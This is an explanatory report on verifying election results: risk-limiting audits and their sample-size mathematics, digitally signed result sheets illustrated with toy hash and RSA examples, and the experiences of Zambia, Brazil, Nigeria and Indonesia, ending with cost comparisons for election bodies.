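In close races, sampling error can be too large to settle who won or whether a candidate passed a threshold. In Kenya in 2013, an estimate with a one-point margin of error could not have shown whether Kenyatta had passed 50%. Halving the margin requires four times as many stations, or about 6,100 for a half-point margin with the 20-point spread in the example. A careful falsifier could exploit this by keeping changes small. If the additions in Zambia had raised Hichilema's share to 57% instead of 60.5%, the official figure would have been within the margin of error. Only a comparison of individual stations could then have exposed the change, and the commission had not systematically published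 station results.

Nobody is also forced to act on an independent count. On 14 August, the day after the vote, the commission suspended counting and announcements nationwide for six hours, citing violence against polling staff and alleged ballot box theft, according to the European Union's observer mission (EU EOM, 2026). DW (2026) reported that the commission declared Hichilema elected on 18 August with five constituencies still to be tallied. allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026) describes police sealing off the courts on 24 August, the day before the deadline for petitions. The monitors had found evidence of added votes in 30 constituencies, but no court heard argument about it.

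### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks the ballots themselves instead of the result sheets. In the simplest version, called ballot polling, officials proceed as follows:

1. They list how many ballots each box holds. This list is called a ballot manifest.
2. They publish the result and set a risk limit, α, which is the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner.
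3. They generate random numbers in public, for example from dice rolls, and use them to pick ballots from the manifest.
4. They fetch those ballots, read them by hand in front of observers, and update a measure of the evidence.
5. They stop if the evidence reaches a threshold set by α. Otherwise they draw more ballots or move to a full hand count, which replaces the reported result if the two disagree.

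Under BRAVO, a common rule for the fourth step, auditors start with the number 1. Suppose A has officially beaten B by 55% to 45%, a margin, m, of 0.10. The auditors multiply the running number by 1 + m, or 1.1, for every ballot with a vote for A, and by 1 − m, or 0.9, for every ballot with a vote for B. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when it reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

If the reported result is right, 600 ballots should include about 330 for A and 270 for B. The number is then 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, which is just enough to stop the audit. If the race was really a tie, 300 ballots for each candidate would give about 0.05, and the audit would continue. In a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the number by 1.1 as by 0.9, so its average stays at 1. Because the number also starts at 1 and cannot become negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which gives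 the 5% guarantee. If A really lost, the chance is even smaller.

The same rule gives the approximate size of the sample. When the reported result is right, each ballot adds on average about m²/2 to the logarithm of the running number, which has to reach ln(1/α). Therefore:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m²

With a risk limit of 5%, the audit sample is about 600 ballots at a margin of ten percentage points and 60,000 at a margin of one. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so a small constituency needs as many ballots as a large one at the same margin. The monitors estimated that the average Zambian constituency had about 21,000 ballots in August 2026, so officials there would do better to recount every ballot in a parliamentary race decided by one point.

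The formula describes a typical audit. Officials who want to finish with a single large draw need more ballots, to allow for an unlucky sample. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) uses American states in the 2016 presidential election to calculate how many ballots would give a 90% chance of finishing in the first round. Athena is a newer stopping rule designed for large draws.

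| State | Margin | BRAVO | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 28.8 points | 181 | 94 |
| Iowa | 10.1 points | 1,520 | 753 |
| Arizona | 3.8 points | 10,732 | 5,204 |
| Florida | 1.2 points | 96,608 | 46,563 |

Even Florida's 46,563 ballots are only about half a percent of the votes cast there, but fetching them from storage across the state would still be a lot of work. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes selecting ballots at the polling places on election night instead. Each ballot has the same small chance of selection, independently of the others, so nobody needs a manifest or a central draw. At a rate of 1%, staff at the invented station would inspect about four of its 417 ballots. With a 5% risk limit, sampling at that rate would almost certainly have confirmed the 2016 result in 42 states. The method could suit countries that count by hand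 at the station, though observers would have to make sure the selection is really random.

In close races, a comparison audit needs far fewer ballots than an audit that only tallies a sample of votes. Auditors check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot, and a few matches are stronger evidence than a few votes for the reported winner. If auditors find no errors, about 600 ballots are enough at a one-point margin. However, hand counts usually produce no records of individual ballots to check against.

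Researchers are still reducing the work that audits require. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) presents a method that needs over 77% fewer ballots than ballot polling in congressional-sized districts with margins between 0.5 and 1 point. It also replaces the exact manifest with a statistically checked one, which makes a polling audit about 27 times faster in a model of California with a three-point margin. Some officials may prefer a less efficient method that they can explain. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) tested four kinds of audit in real contests. It found them inexpensive and manageable but mathematically complex, and suggested that simpler methods might be worth some extra hand counting.

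### Why the paper has to be trustworthy

Every way of counting votes is open to error and manipulation. In *Evidence-Based Elections: Create a Meaningful Paper Trail, Then Audit*, Appel and Stark (2020) therefore argue that officials should have to produce evidence that the reported winner really won, rather than expect people to trust the result until somebody proves fraud.

Anomaly tests cannot show that an election was honest, because they take an honest election as their null model, and failing to reject a null model does not confirm it. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that a risk-limiting audit instead tests the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong. If the evidence is too weak to reject that hypothesis, officials have to count all the ballots. Officials can still use anomaly tests to choose additional boxes to open.

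This argument is convincing where reliable ballots exist, but an audit can only establish what a full hand count of the surviving paper would show. In Vlasikha, where somebody apparently replaced the ballots overnight, an audit of the boxes would have confirmed the false result. Paperless machines leave nothing to audit. National Academies' *Moving to Evidence-Based Elections* lists Kentucky, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Tennessee as states that once voted almost entirely without paper, which made a statewide recount impossible. Where a machine prints the ballot for the voter, it may print the wrong name, and if the voter does not notice, the audit will count that name. Verified Voting's *The Role of Risk-Limiting Audits in Evidence-Based Elections* notes that an audit cannot determine whether voters checked their ballots.

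*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore calls for a compliance audit as well. Auditors compare the number of ballots with the number of voters in the poll books, inspect seals and storage, and read the logs of who handled the boxes. If these checks do not show that the ballots are complete and genuine, no sample of them can confirm the winner. This condition is hard to meet in the countries where officials are most likely to falsify results. According to the human rights lawyer Linda Kasonde, only police and soldiers had access to the ballots during the six-hour suspension in Zambia (allAfrica, *How Zambia Defeated an Election Petition Without Ever Arguing the Case*, 2026).

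Copies of the results made on election night can partly make up for poor custody of the ballots. If monitors recorded 228 votes for A and 174 for B before anyone moved the box, and a later recount finds 288 and 114, somebody has changed the ballots or the monitors were wrong. If recounts match the monitors' figures at that station and at dozens of others chosen at random, large-scale replacement of the ballots after the count is very unlikely, even if the storage logs are missing.

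## Signed and machine-checked result sheets in use

Copies made on election night can expose later changes only if people can tell a genuine copy from an altered one. They can compare it with other copies or check its digital signature, a code, made with a secret key, that shows who issued the file and that it has not changed since. Brazil digitally signs the result of every voting machine. For its presidential election on 16 January 2027, Nigeria will instead use a program on the accreditation device to check each polling unit's arithmetic before officials can upload the result.

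### Hashes and signatures

Signing starts with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A toy hash for the invented station could multiply A's votes by 7 and B's by 3, add the products, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The true result of 228 to 174 gives 1,596 + 522 = 2,118, so the hash is 81. If somebody changes the result to 288 to 114, the hash becomes 30. Anyone who wrote down 81 on election night will notice the change.

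The toy hash is easy to defeat, because 231 to 167 also gives 81. SHA-256, a real hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has a practical way to find two files that share one. The hash also depends on every part of the file, so saving a photograph of a result sheet at lower quality changes it as completely as rewriting a number does.

A hash cannot show who made a file, since a forger can simply calculate a new one for the forged sheet. A signature can, because it uses two linked keys, one secret and one public. In a miniature version of RSA, a common signature method, the secret key is 103, the public key is 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 143:

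1. The election body's device hashes the result and gets 81.
2. It raises 81 to the power of 103 and keeps the remainder, 42. This is the signature.
3. The election body publishes the result together with the signature.
4. A voter raises 42 to the power of 7 and gets a remainder of 81.
5. The voter hashes the published result. If the hash is also 81, the signature is valid. A result of 288 to 114 would give 30, so the check would fail.

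Anyone can check the signature, but making one requires the secret key, as Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) stresses in its glossary of election technology. In the miniature version, a forger could work out the secret key, 103, by factoring 143 into 11 × 13. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody can factor this way.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, not that the count was true. If the presiding officer enters a false result of 288 to 114 before the device signs, the signature will still be valid.

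A signature also does not show when a result was signed, so an insider who controls the key could sign a second version a day later. Party agents can guard against this by keeping a copy of the first signed result, or at least its hash. Two different validly signed results for the same station would prove that someone had misused the key or that officials had issued a correction without saying so.

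### Provenance records for photographs

Photographs often carry information about when and where someone took them, but anyone can edit it with ordinary software. C2PA, a standard named after the industry group behind it, adds a signature to this information. It works as follows:

1. The camera or app records statements about the photograph, such as the time and the device.
2. It hashes the image and the statements, and lists the hashes in a provenance record.
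3. It signs the record with a key. An attached certificate identifies the key's owner, for example a camera manufacturer.
4. If someone edits the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed record that describes the edit and refers to the first.
5. A viewer recalculates the hashes and checks the signatures.

With such a record, an investigator could distinguish a photograph taken on a presiding officer's device from an AI-generated image. But many websites and messaging apps remove the record, so its absence is not evidence of forgery. A results portal that shrinks images to save space would also break the link to the original unless its software recorded the change. And a photograph of a forged paper sheet can have a valid record, because the photograph itself is genuine.

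### Brazil's signed station results

Brazil's electronic voting machines each produce a station result, the *boletim de urna*, as soon as voting ends, as Agência Brasil's *Boletim de Urna permite conferir totalização dos votos; entenda* (2026) explains. Band Amazonas reports that the machine issues five copies, each with a QR code. The rules require officials to post one copy at the polling place, according to *Resposta Tecnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022), a technical reply to a complaint from the party of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro.

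Brazil's QR codes come with a digital signature, unlike the codes in the dispute over Venezuela's sheets, which could not prove that the sheets were genuine. TSE's *QR Code no Boletim de Urna* (2024), a manual for app developers, sets out the format and the signature. The TSE says it publishes these instructions so that anyone can write their own reader and check that a result is authentic and complete. People who distrust the court therefore don't have to rely on its app.

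The electoral court also puts each machine's result file online, so parties and journalists can add up the national total themselves. In 2022 Brazil's federal audit court said it would check the printed results from a sample of 4,161 machines. A random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one altered result if one in every 1,400 is altered.

These checks cover everything that happens after the machine produces its result, but they are weaker on what happens before. The machine calculates the station result from its digital vote record, a list of all votes in an order that does not reveal who cast them. Parties can obtain this record and recount it with their own software, according to *Urna Eletronica Transparencia*. But if a faulty program recorded votes for B as votes for A, the vote record and the station result would still match, and both would have valid signatures.

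A TSE official quoted in the same document considers the digital record safer than a paper ballot, which somebody could steal, tear or mark. That is a fair point about tampering after the vote, but voters cannot look at a file inside a machine to see what will be counted, as they can with a paper ballot.

The court responds with a public test in which officials compare hand-filled paper ballots with the electronic system's result (TSE, *Como funciona o Teste de Integridade*, 2026). A match is good evidence against an ordinary programming error, which should affect test votes and real votes alike. The test cannot replace a recount because it does not check the votes that voters cast.

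### Nigeria's Form e-EC8A

Nigeria votes on paper and counts by hand, so its electronic form has to start from numbers that an official types in. allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026) and ThisDay's *INEC Tests BVAS, IReV in Mock Election* (2026) describe most of the procedure:

1. After the count, the presiding officer fills in and signs the paper result sheet, Form EC8A, and any agents present countersign it.
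2. The officer types the same figures into Form e-EC8A on the accreditation device.
3. The device checks that total votes do not exceed accredited voters and that the parties' votes add up to the total of valid votes.
4. If either check fails, the device blocks the upload until the officer has corrected the figures.
5. If both succeed, the result goes to the portal. Without a network, the device stores it in encrypted form and sends it once the officer comes within range on the way to the ward collation centre.
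6. At collation, officers compare the paper sheet with the accreditation record and the image on the portal, in front of agents and observers, before they enter any figures.

At the invented station, 420 voters were accredited and 417 ballots were in the box. If the presiding officer adds 13 votes to A's 228, the sheet shows 241 + 174 + 15 = 430 ballots from 420 voters, and the device blocks it. If the officer instead moves 60 votes from B to A, the ballot total stays at 417 and the upload goes through.

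| Change at the invented station | Check at upload | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 votes added for A, making 430 | Blocks it | The accreditation total |
| 60 votes moved before the upload | Passes it | An agent's copy of the honest result, or the ballots |
| 60 votes moved on the paper sheet after the upload | Has already taken place | The image on the portal |
| 60 ballots stuffed and accreditation raised to 480 | Passes it | An observer's own count of the voters, or the device's log |

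The third row shows the benefit of the system. Once the honest result is on the portal, a collation officer can no longer change the paper unseen. INEC promises too much about the case in the second row. Its director of voter education, Victoria Eta-Messi, said that officials who tried to cheat would not succeed. The commission also said the device would block figures that differ from the paper sheet. But the officer types in those figures, and neither of the two checks that INEC has described compares them with the handwriting on the sheet.

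The African Democratic Congress (ADC), an opposition party, raised a related objection, reported in allAfrica's *ADC Questions INEC Over 37,712 Mock Result Sheets, Demands Independent Audit* (2026). The ADC described a hypothetical polling unit with 113 accredited voters and 108 ballots. If someone changed these figures to 740 and 735, the vote total would still be below the number of accredited voters, even though 627 of the votes would be false.

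The device's log could expose this, provided nobody can rewrite it. INEC now assigns at most 850 registered voters to a device, so all 740 could be assigned to one. In the mock exercise described below, accreditation took one to two minutes per voter in most of the units where observers timed it. Even at one minute each, 740 accreditations would take more than twice the six-hour voting period. A log with a time for each voter is much harder to falsify convincingly than a single total.

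INEC should also keep every entry that the device rejects. Nigerian law tells the presiding officer to cancel a result with more votes than accredited voters, but the electronic form allows another attempt. An honest official can use it to correct a slip, but a dishonest one learns that the figures were too high and can enter lower ones. With the first attempt on record, investigators can later ask why an entry changed from 430 to 417.

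INEC officials have described encryption and arithmetic checks, but no signature that the public can verify. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering a result on its way to the portal, but it does not let a voter check whether an image on social media came from INEC.

### The mock exercise of November 2026

INEC tested the system on 28 November 2026 in 17,676 polling units, two in each of the country's 8,838 wards. Voters used dummy ballots with invented parties. The equipment largely worked, according to reports from across the country in *INEC’s mock poll reveals strength, gaps* (Itua, 2026), but officials in Kano had to return a device that kept showing a wrong-password error.

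The observer group Yiaga Africa visited 300 units. Only 36% had started by 9:30 a.m., an hour after the official opening, as allAfrica's *Pt State of the Race* (2026) reports. At some units the device failed to scan and upload the result sheet even after several attempts (Eboesomi (2026), in *Yiaga flags BVAS malfunctions, 47-ward gap in INEC’s mock election exercise*, gives the group's account). Iriekpen (2026), in *Is INEC Really Ready for 2027 Elections?*, lists further findings:

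- The results portal had 8,791 wards instead of 8,838, and 176,846 polling units instead of INEC's official 177,299. Results from the missing 453 units might have nowhere to go.
- Some presiding officers connected the device through their own phones, which Yiaga considers a security risk.
- Yiaga wants the portal to refuse any result that arrives before voting ends at 2:30 p.m.

The last proposal is sensible and easy to carry out, since a result sent before counting could have started must be a mistake or false. Having the device sign each result before sending it would reduce the danger from the phones, because an attacker on the network could delay or block the file but could not change it unnoticed.

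The mock exercise was a weak test of the portal's capacity. INEC blames the volume of data for the portal's failure during the 2023 presidential election. On 16 January, Nigerians will elect a president and both houses of the National Assembly, so each polling unit will produce three result sheets, for a total of about 532,000. The ADC examined 37,712 sheets from the mock exercise, about 7% of that number. Turnout was also very low in places. At one unit in Kano, eight of 736 registered voters had voted when a reporter visited.

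The ADC found no visible camera, time or location data on any of the 37,712 images. It conceded that this does not show that anyone altered them, because a portal may remove such data from the public copy. Even if restored, the data would be weak evidence because people can edit it. INEC could instead publish a hash of each original file on upload and let auditors check the originals against the hashes later.

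On 5 December Martin Uwakwe, who runs an election-data company, alleged that two of the mock sheets, from Central School Omuma and Amimo Town Hall in Imo State, had the same figures for parties, registered voters, accredited voters and ballots, and the same presiding officer's signature. Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, found that both sheets had the same date but only one had agents' signatures. allAfrica's *2027 Politics Watch* (2026) reports that INEC asked on 7 December for photographs of the sheets and that nobody yet knows what caused the apparent duplication.

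An official may have uploaded a practice sheet or filled in two forms from one template, which would matter less in a rehearsal than in an election. But each sheet could pass the device's arithmetic checks separately, so only a comparison between stations reveals the problem. INEC can automate this comparison because it already knows how many voters are on each unit's register. Unless the two registers are the same size, at least one of these sheets has the wrong number of registered voters.

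The rehearsal also led to a false national result, published by a website called the Nigeria Election Intelligence System. Its figures reportedly put a presidential candidate ahead with more than five million votes. allAfrica's *INEC, APC Disown Platform Publishing Purported Mock Election Results* (2026) reports that the real ballots offered choices such as AQUA, COAL and GOLD, and that the site's total exceeded 17 million votes. That would be more than 960 votes per polling unit, in an exercise where many units were almost empty. The ruling party said the website described its process as a simulation. Misleading people did not require a forged result sheet, and the arithmetic checks on INEC's devices cannot stop a false total that never passes through them.

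### Legal status and the paper fallback

Lawmakers and civil society groups questioned the form at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November (allAfrica, *NASS Panel, PLAC Query INEC for Introducing New Result Verification Form*, 2026). Clement Nwankwo, who heads the policy centre PLAC, called it "a backroom activity" not recognised by law, because the Electoral Act mentions only the paper form. INEC replied that the electronic version only verifies the paper one, which remains the primary document. The Act also lets INEC decide which forms to use and issue guidelines on procedure.

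INEC probably has the better argument that it may use the form. It is harder to say what happens when the form blocks a result. The Act makes the paper sheet the basis for collation if communication problems prevent transmission, but that does not cover a device that rejects a result because the party votes do not add up. If the officer cannot resolve the error, one party may argue that the signed paper counts, and another that a result INEC's system rejected cannot be valid. A speaker from the Kimpact Development Initiative, another civil society group, asked for rules on reconciling the two forms, and INEC should publish them before the vote.

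Under the fallback, when a unit's upload fails, there is no portal image to check the paper sheet against at collation, so a change made in transit would go unnoticed unless agents or observers had copies. Inibehe Effiong, a lawyer, asked INEC to explain how it would guarantee transparency in such cases. One inexpensive safeguard is for the presiding officer to read out the figures and let everyone present photograph the sheet before it leaves the unit.

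### Machines that read result sheets

Software that reads handwriting could supply the comparison that e-EC8A lacks by reading the photographed sheet and flagging any result whose typed figures differ. However, even a small error rate per digit would affect many sheets. If a sheet has 30 handwritten digits and the software reads each correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it reads the whole sheet correctly is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Across Nigeria's 177,299 polling units, about 46,000 sheets for a single contest would contain at least one misread digit. At 99.9% accuracy, about 5,200 would.

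Indonesia's election commission used such software in the general election of 14 February 2024, which had more than 820,000 polling stations. Officials photographed the handwritten forms with an app called Sirekap. The app read the numbers and sent them to a public website, which showed them beside the images. The software misread many numbers, and some stations seemed to have far more votes than the roughly 300 voters assigned to them. A day after the vote, the commission's chairman acknowledged that figures from more than 2,000 stations were wrong. Critics saw the errors as signs of fraud in favour of the leading candidate, Prabowo Subianto. In March the commission removed the running totals from the website but kept the images.

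The misreadings damaged trust in the count but did not determine the official result, because officials added up the paper results separately, level by level. The commission erred by publishing the software's readings as running totals before people had checked them. For example, misreading the first digit of A's 228 votes as an 8 adds 600 votes, more than everyone who voted at the station. A simple rule could have held back such a figure.

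Checking the arithmetic on the sheet helps to find misread digits, since 828, 174 and 15 do not add up to 417, but it cannot distinguish them from officials' own mistakes, which the Mexican sheets showed are common. It is therefore safer for one person to type in the figures while the software reads the image independently, and for a second person to review every disagreement. If the first person and the software disagreed on 4% of Nigeria's sheets, staff would have to check about 7,100 per contest. At two minutes each, that is about 236 hours of work, or one working day for 30 people.

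This comparison would catch an officer who writes 228 on paper and types 288. It would miss one who writes 288 in both places.

Gómez and Martínez Elebi (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y gestión electoral*, surveyed 13 election authorities in ten Latin American countries, not including Brazil, and interviewed officials from several of them. The authorities mostly used AI for chatbots, disinformation monitoring and administrative work, and only exceptionally to validate results. Some had no clear rules on human supervision for the tools they already used. Their caution about using AI on results seems wise after Indonesia's experience. Nigeria is moving further, and INEC has created an AI division (Oyeyemi, 2026, *INEC deploys AI to detect electoral fraud, deepfakes*).

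### What election bodies can adopt

An election body with little money can still give agents signed copies, post a sheet at every station and publish all station results. A body with reliable devices and technical staff can add signed images and downloadable data. Random audits depend instead on the ability to keep paper ballots safe for weeks.

The costs below are rough illustrations for a country with Nigeria's 177,299 polling units. They assume $10 a day for each worker, guard or party agent, $1 for a set of self-copying forms and $100 for a device. They also assume that each result takes two typists three minutes, and that an audit needs one working day for every box that staff open. Ballots are assumed to be watched in each of 774 local government areas by two guards at a time, in three daily shifts for 30 days.

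| | Copies and publication | Signed images and open data | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the election body | $0.2 million | $18 million, much less if it already has devices | $1.4 million for guards, plus $6,000 to $0.5 million for opening boxes |
| Cost to others | $1.8 million for each party that sends agents everywhere | Little | Observers' time |
| The law must | Entitle agents to copies and set a deadline for publication | Recognise signatures and say which record prevails | Let auditors open boxes and let a full count replace the result |
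| Likely failure | Stations without independent agents | Stolen keys, missing uploads | Ballots that someone replaced or added |
| 60 votes moved before the upload | Exposed by an honest agent's copy | Not exposed | Exposed if auditors recount that station |

The audit range covers margins from ten points, which require about 600 ballots, to one point, which requires about 60,000 ballots from some 51,000 boxes. The audit tests whether the right candidate won, so it may never check the invented station. The estimates leave out transport, training and software, which could easily cost more than the items in the table. *INEC unveils system to block inconsistent election results* (Agbo, 2026) reports that the commission is recruiting more than 1.41 million temporary staff for the 2027 elections, which gives an idea of the training involved.

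Copies and full publication should come first everywhere. They are cheap, people without technical knowledge can check them, and they expose changes made to the numbers after the station count, which observers found in Afghanistan and Zambia. Their main weakness is that poor parties cannot pay for agents. Several parties could share agents, or independent observers could photograph the posted sheets at a random sample of stations. The trials in Uganda and Afghanistan cost $40 to $210 per centre, so visiting 1,500 stations at that rate would cost $60,000 to $315,000. The law must also allow people to publish their photographs, which was uncertain in practice in Cameroon.

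Downloadable results should follow almost immediately, because staff have to type them in anyway. Signatures can wait until the devices work nearly everywhere. If every genuine sheet has a signature, people can ignore any unsigned image, however realistic an image generator has made it. Roughly 7% of stations' sheets were still missing from INEC's portal the day after the February 2026 elections. If the same share of stations failed to upload a signed sheet, people couldn't apply this rule to about 12,000 stations in Nigeria, and a forger could claim to have a sheet from one of them.

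A country that counts by hand and can store ballots securely should not postpone audits until it has digital signatures. An audit needs a published result for every station and a list of how many ballots each box contains, but neither has to be signed. If the budget allows only one of the two, audits are the better choice, because they can correct a false count that a signature would only preserve. Where the police or the ruling party control the storerooms, signatures are the better choice, because an audit of replaced ballots would give a false result official approval. The audit money would be better spent there on observers on election night.

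Election bodies can introduce audits gradually. They might begin with a few constituencies, publish the random draw, and recount whole boxes, since recounting boxes is simpler to explain than sampling single ballots. The law should set the audit deadline before the first audit, so that auditors finish before courts stop accepting petitions.

Nigeria does not have time to build a national audit before 16 January, but INEC could still add the 453 missing polling units to its portal, compare every sheet with the unit's registered total, keep the entries that its devices reject, and publish a hash of each original image on election night.
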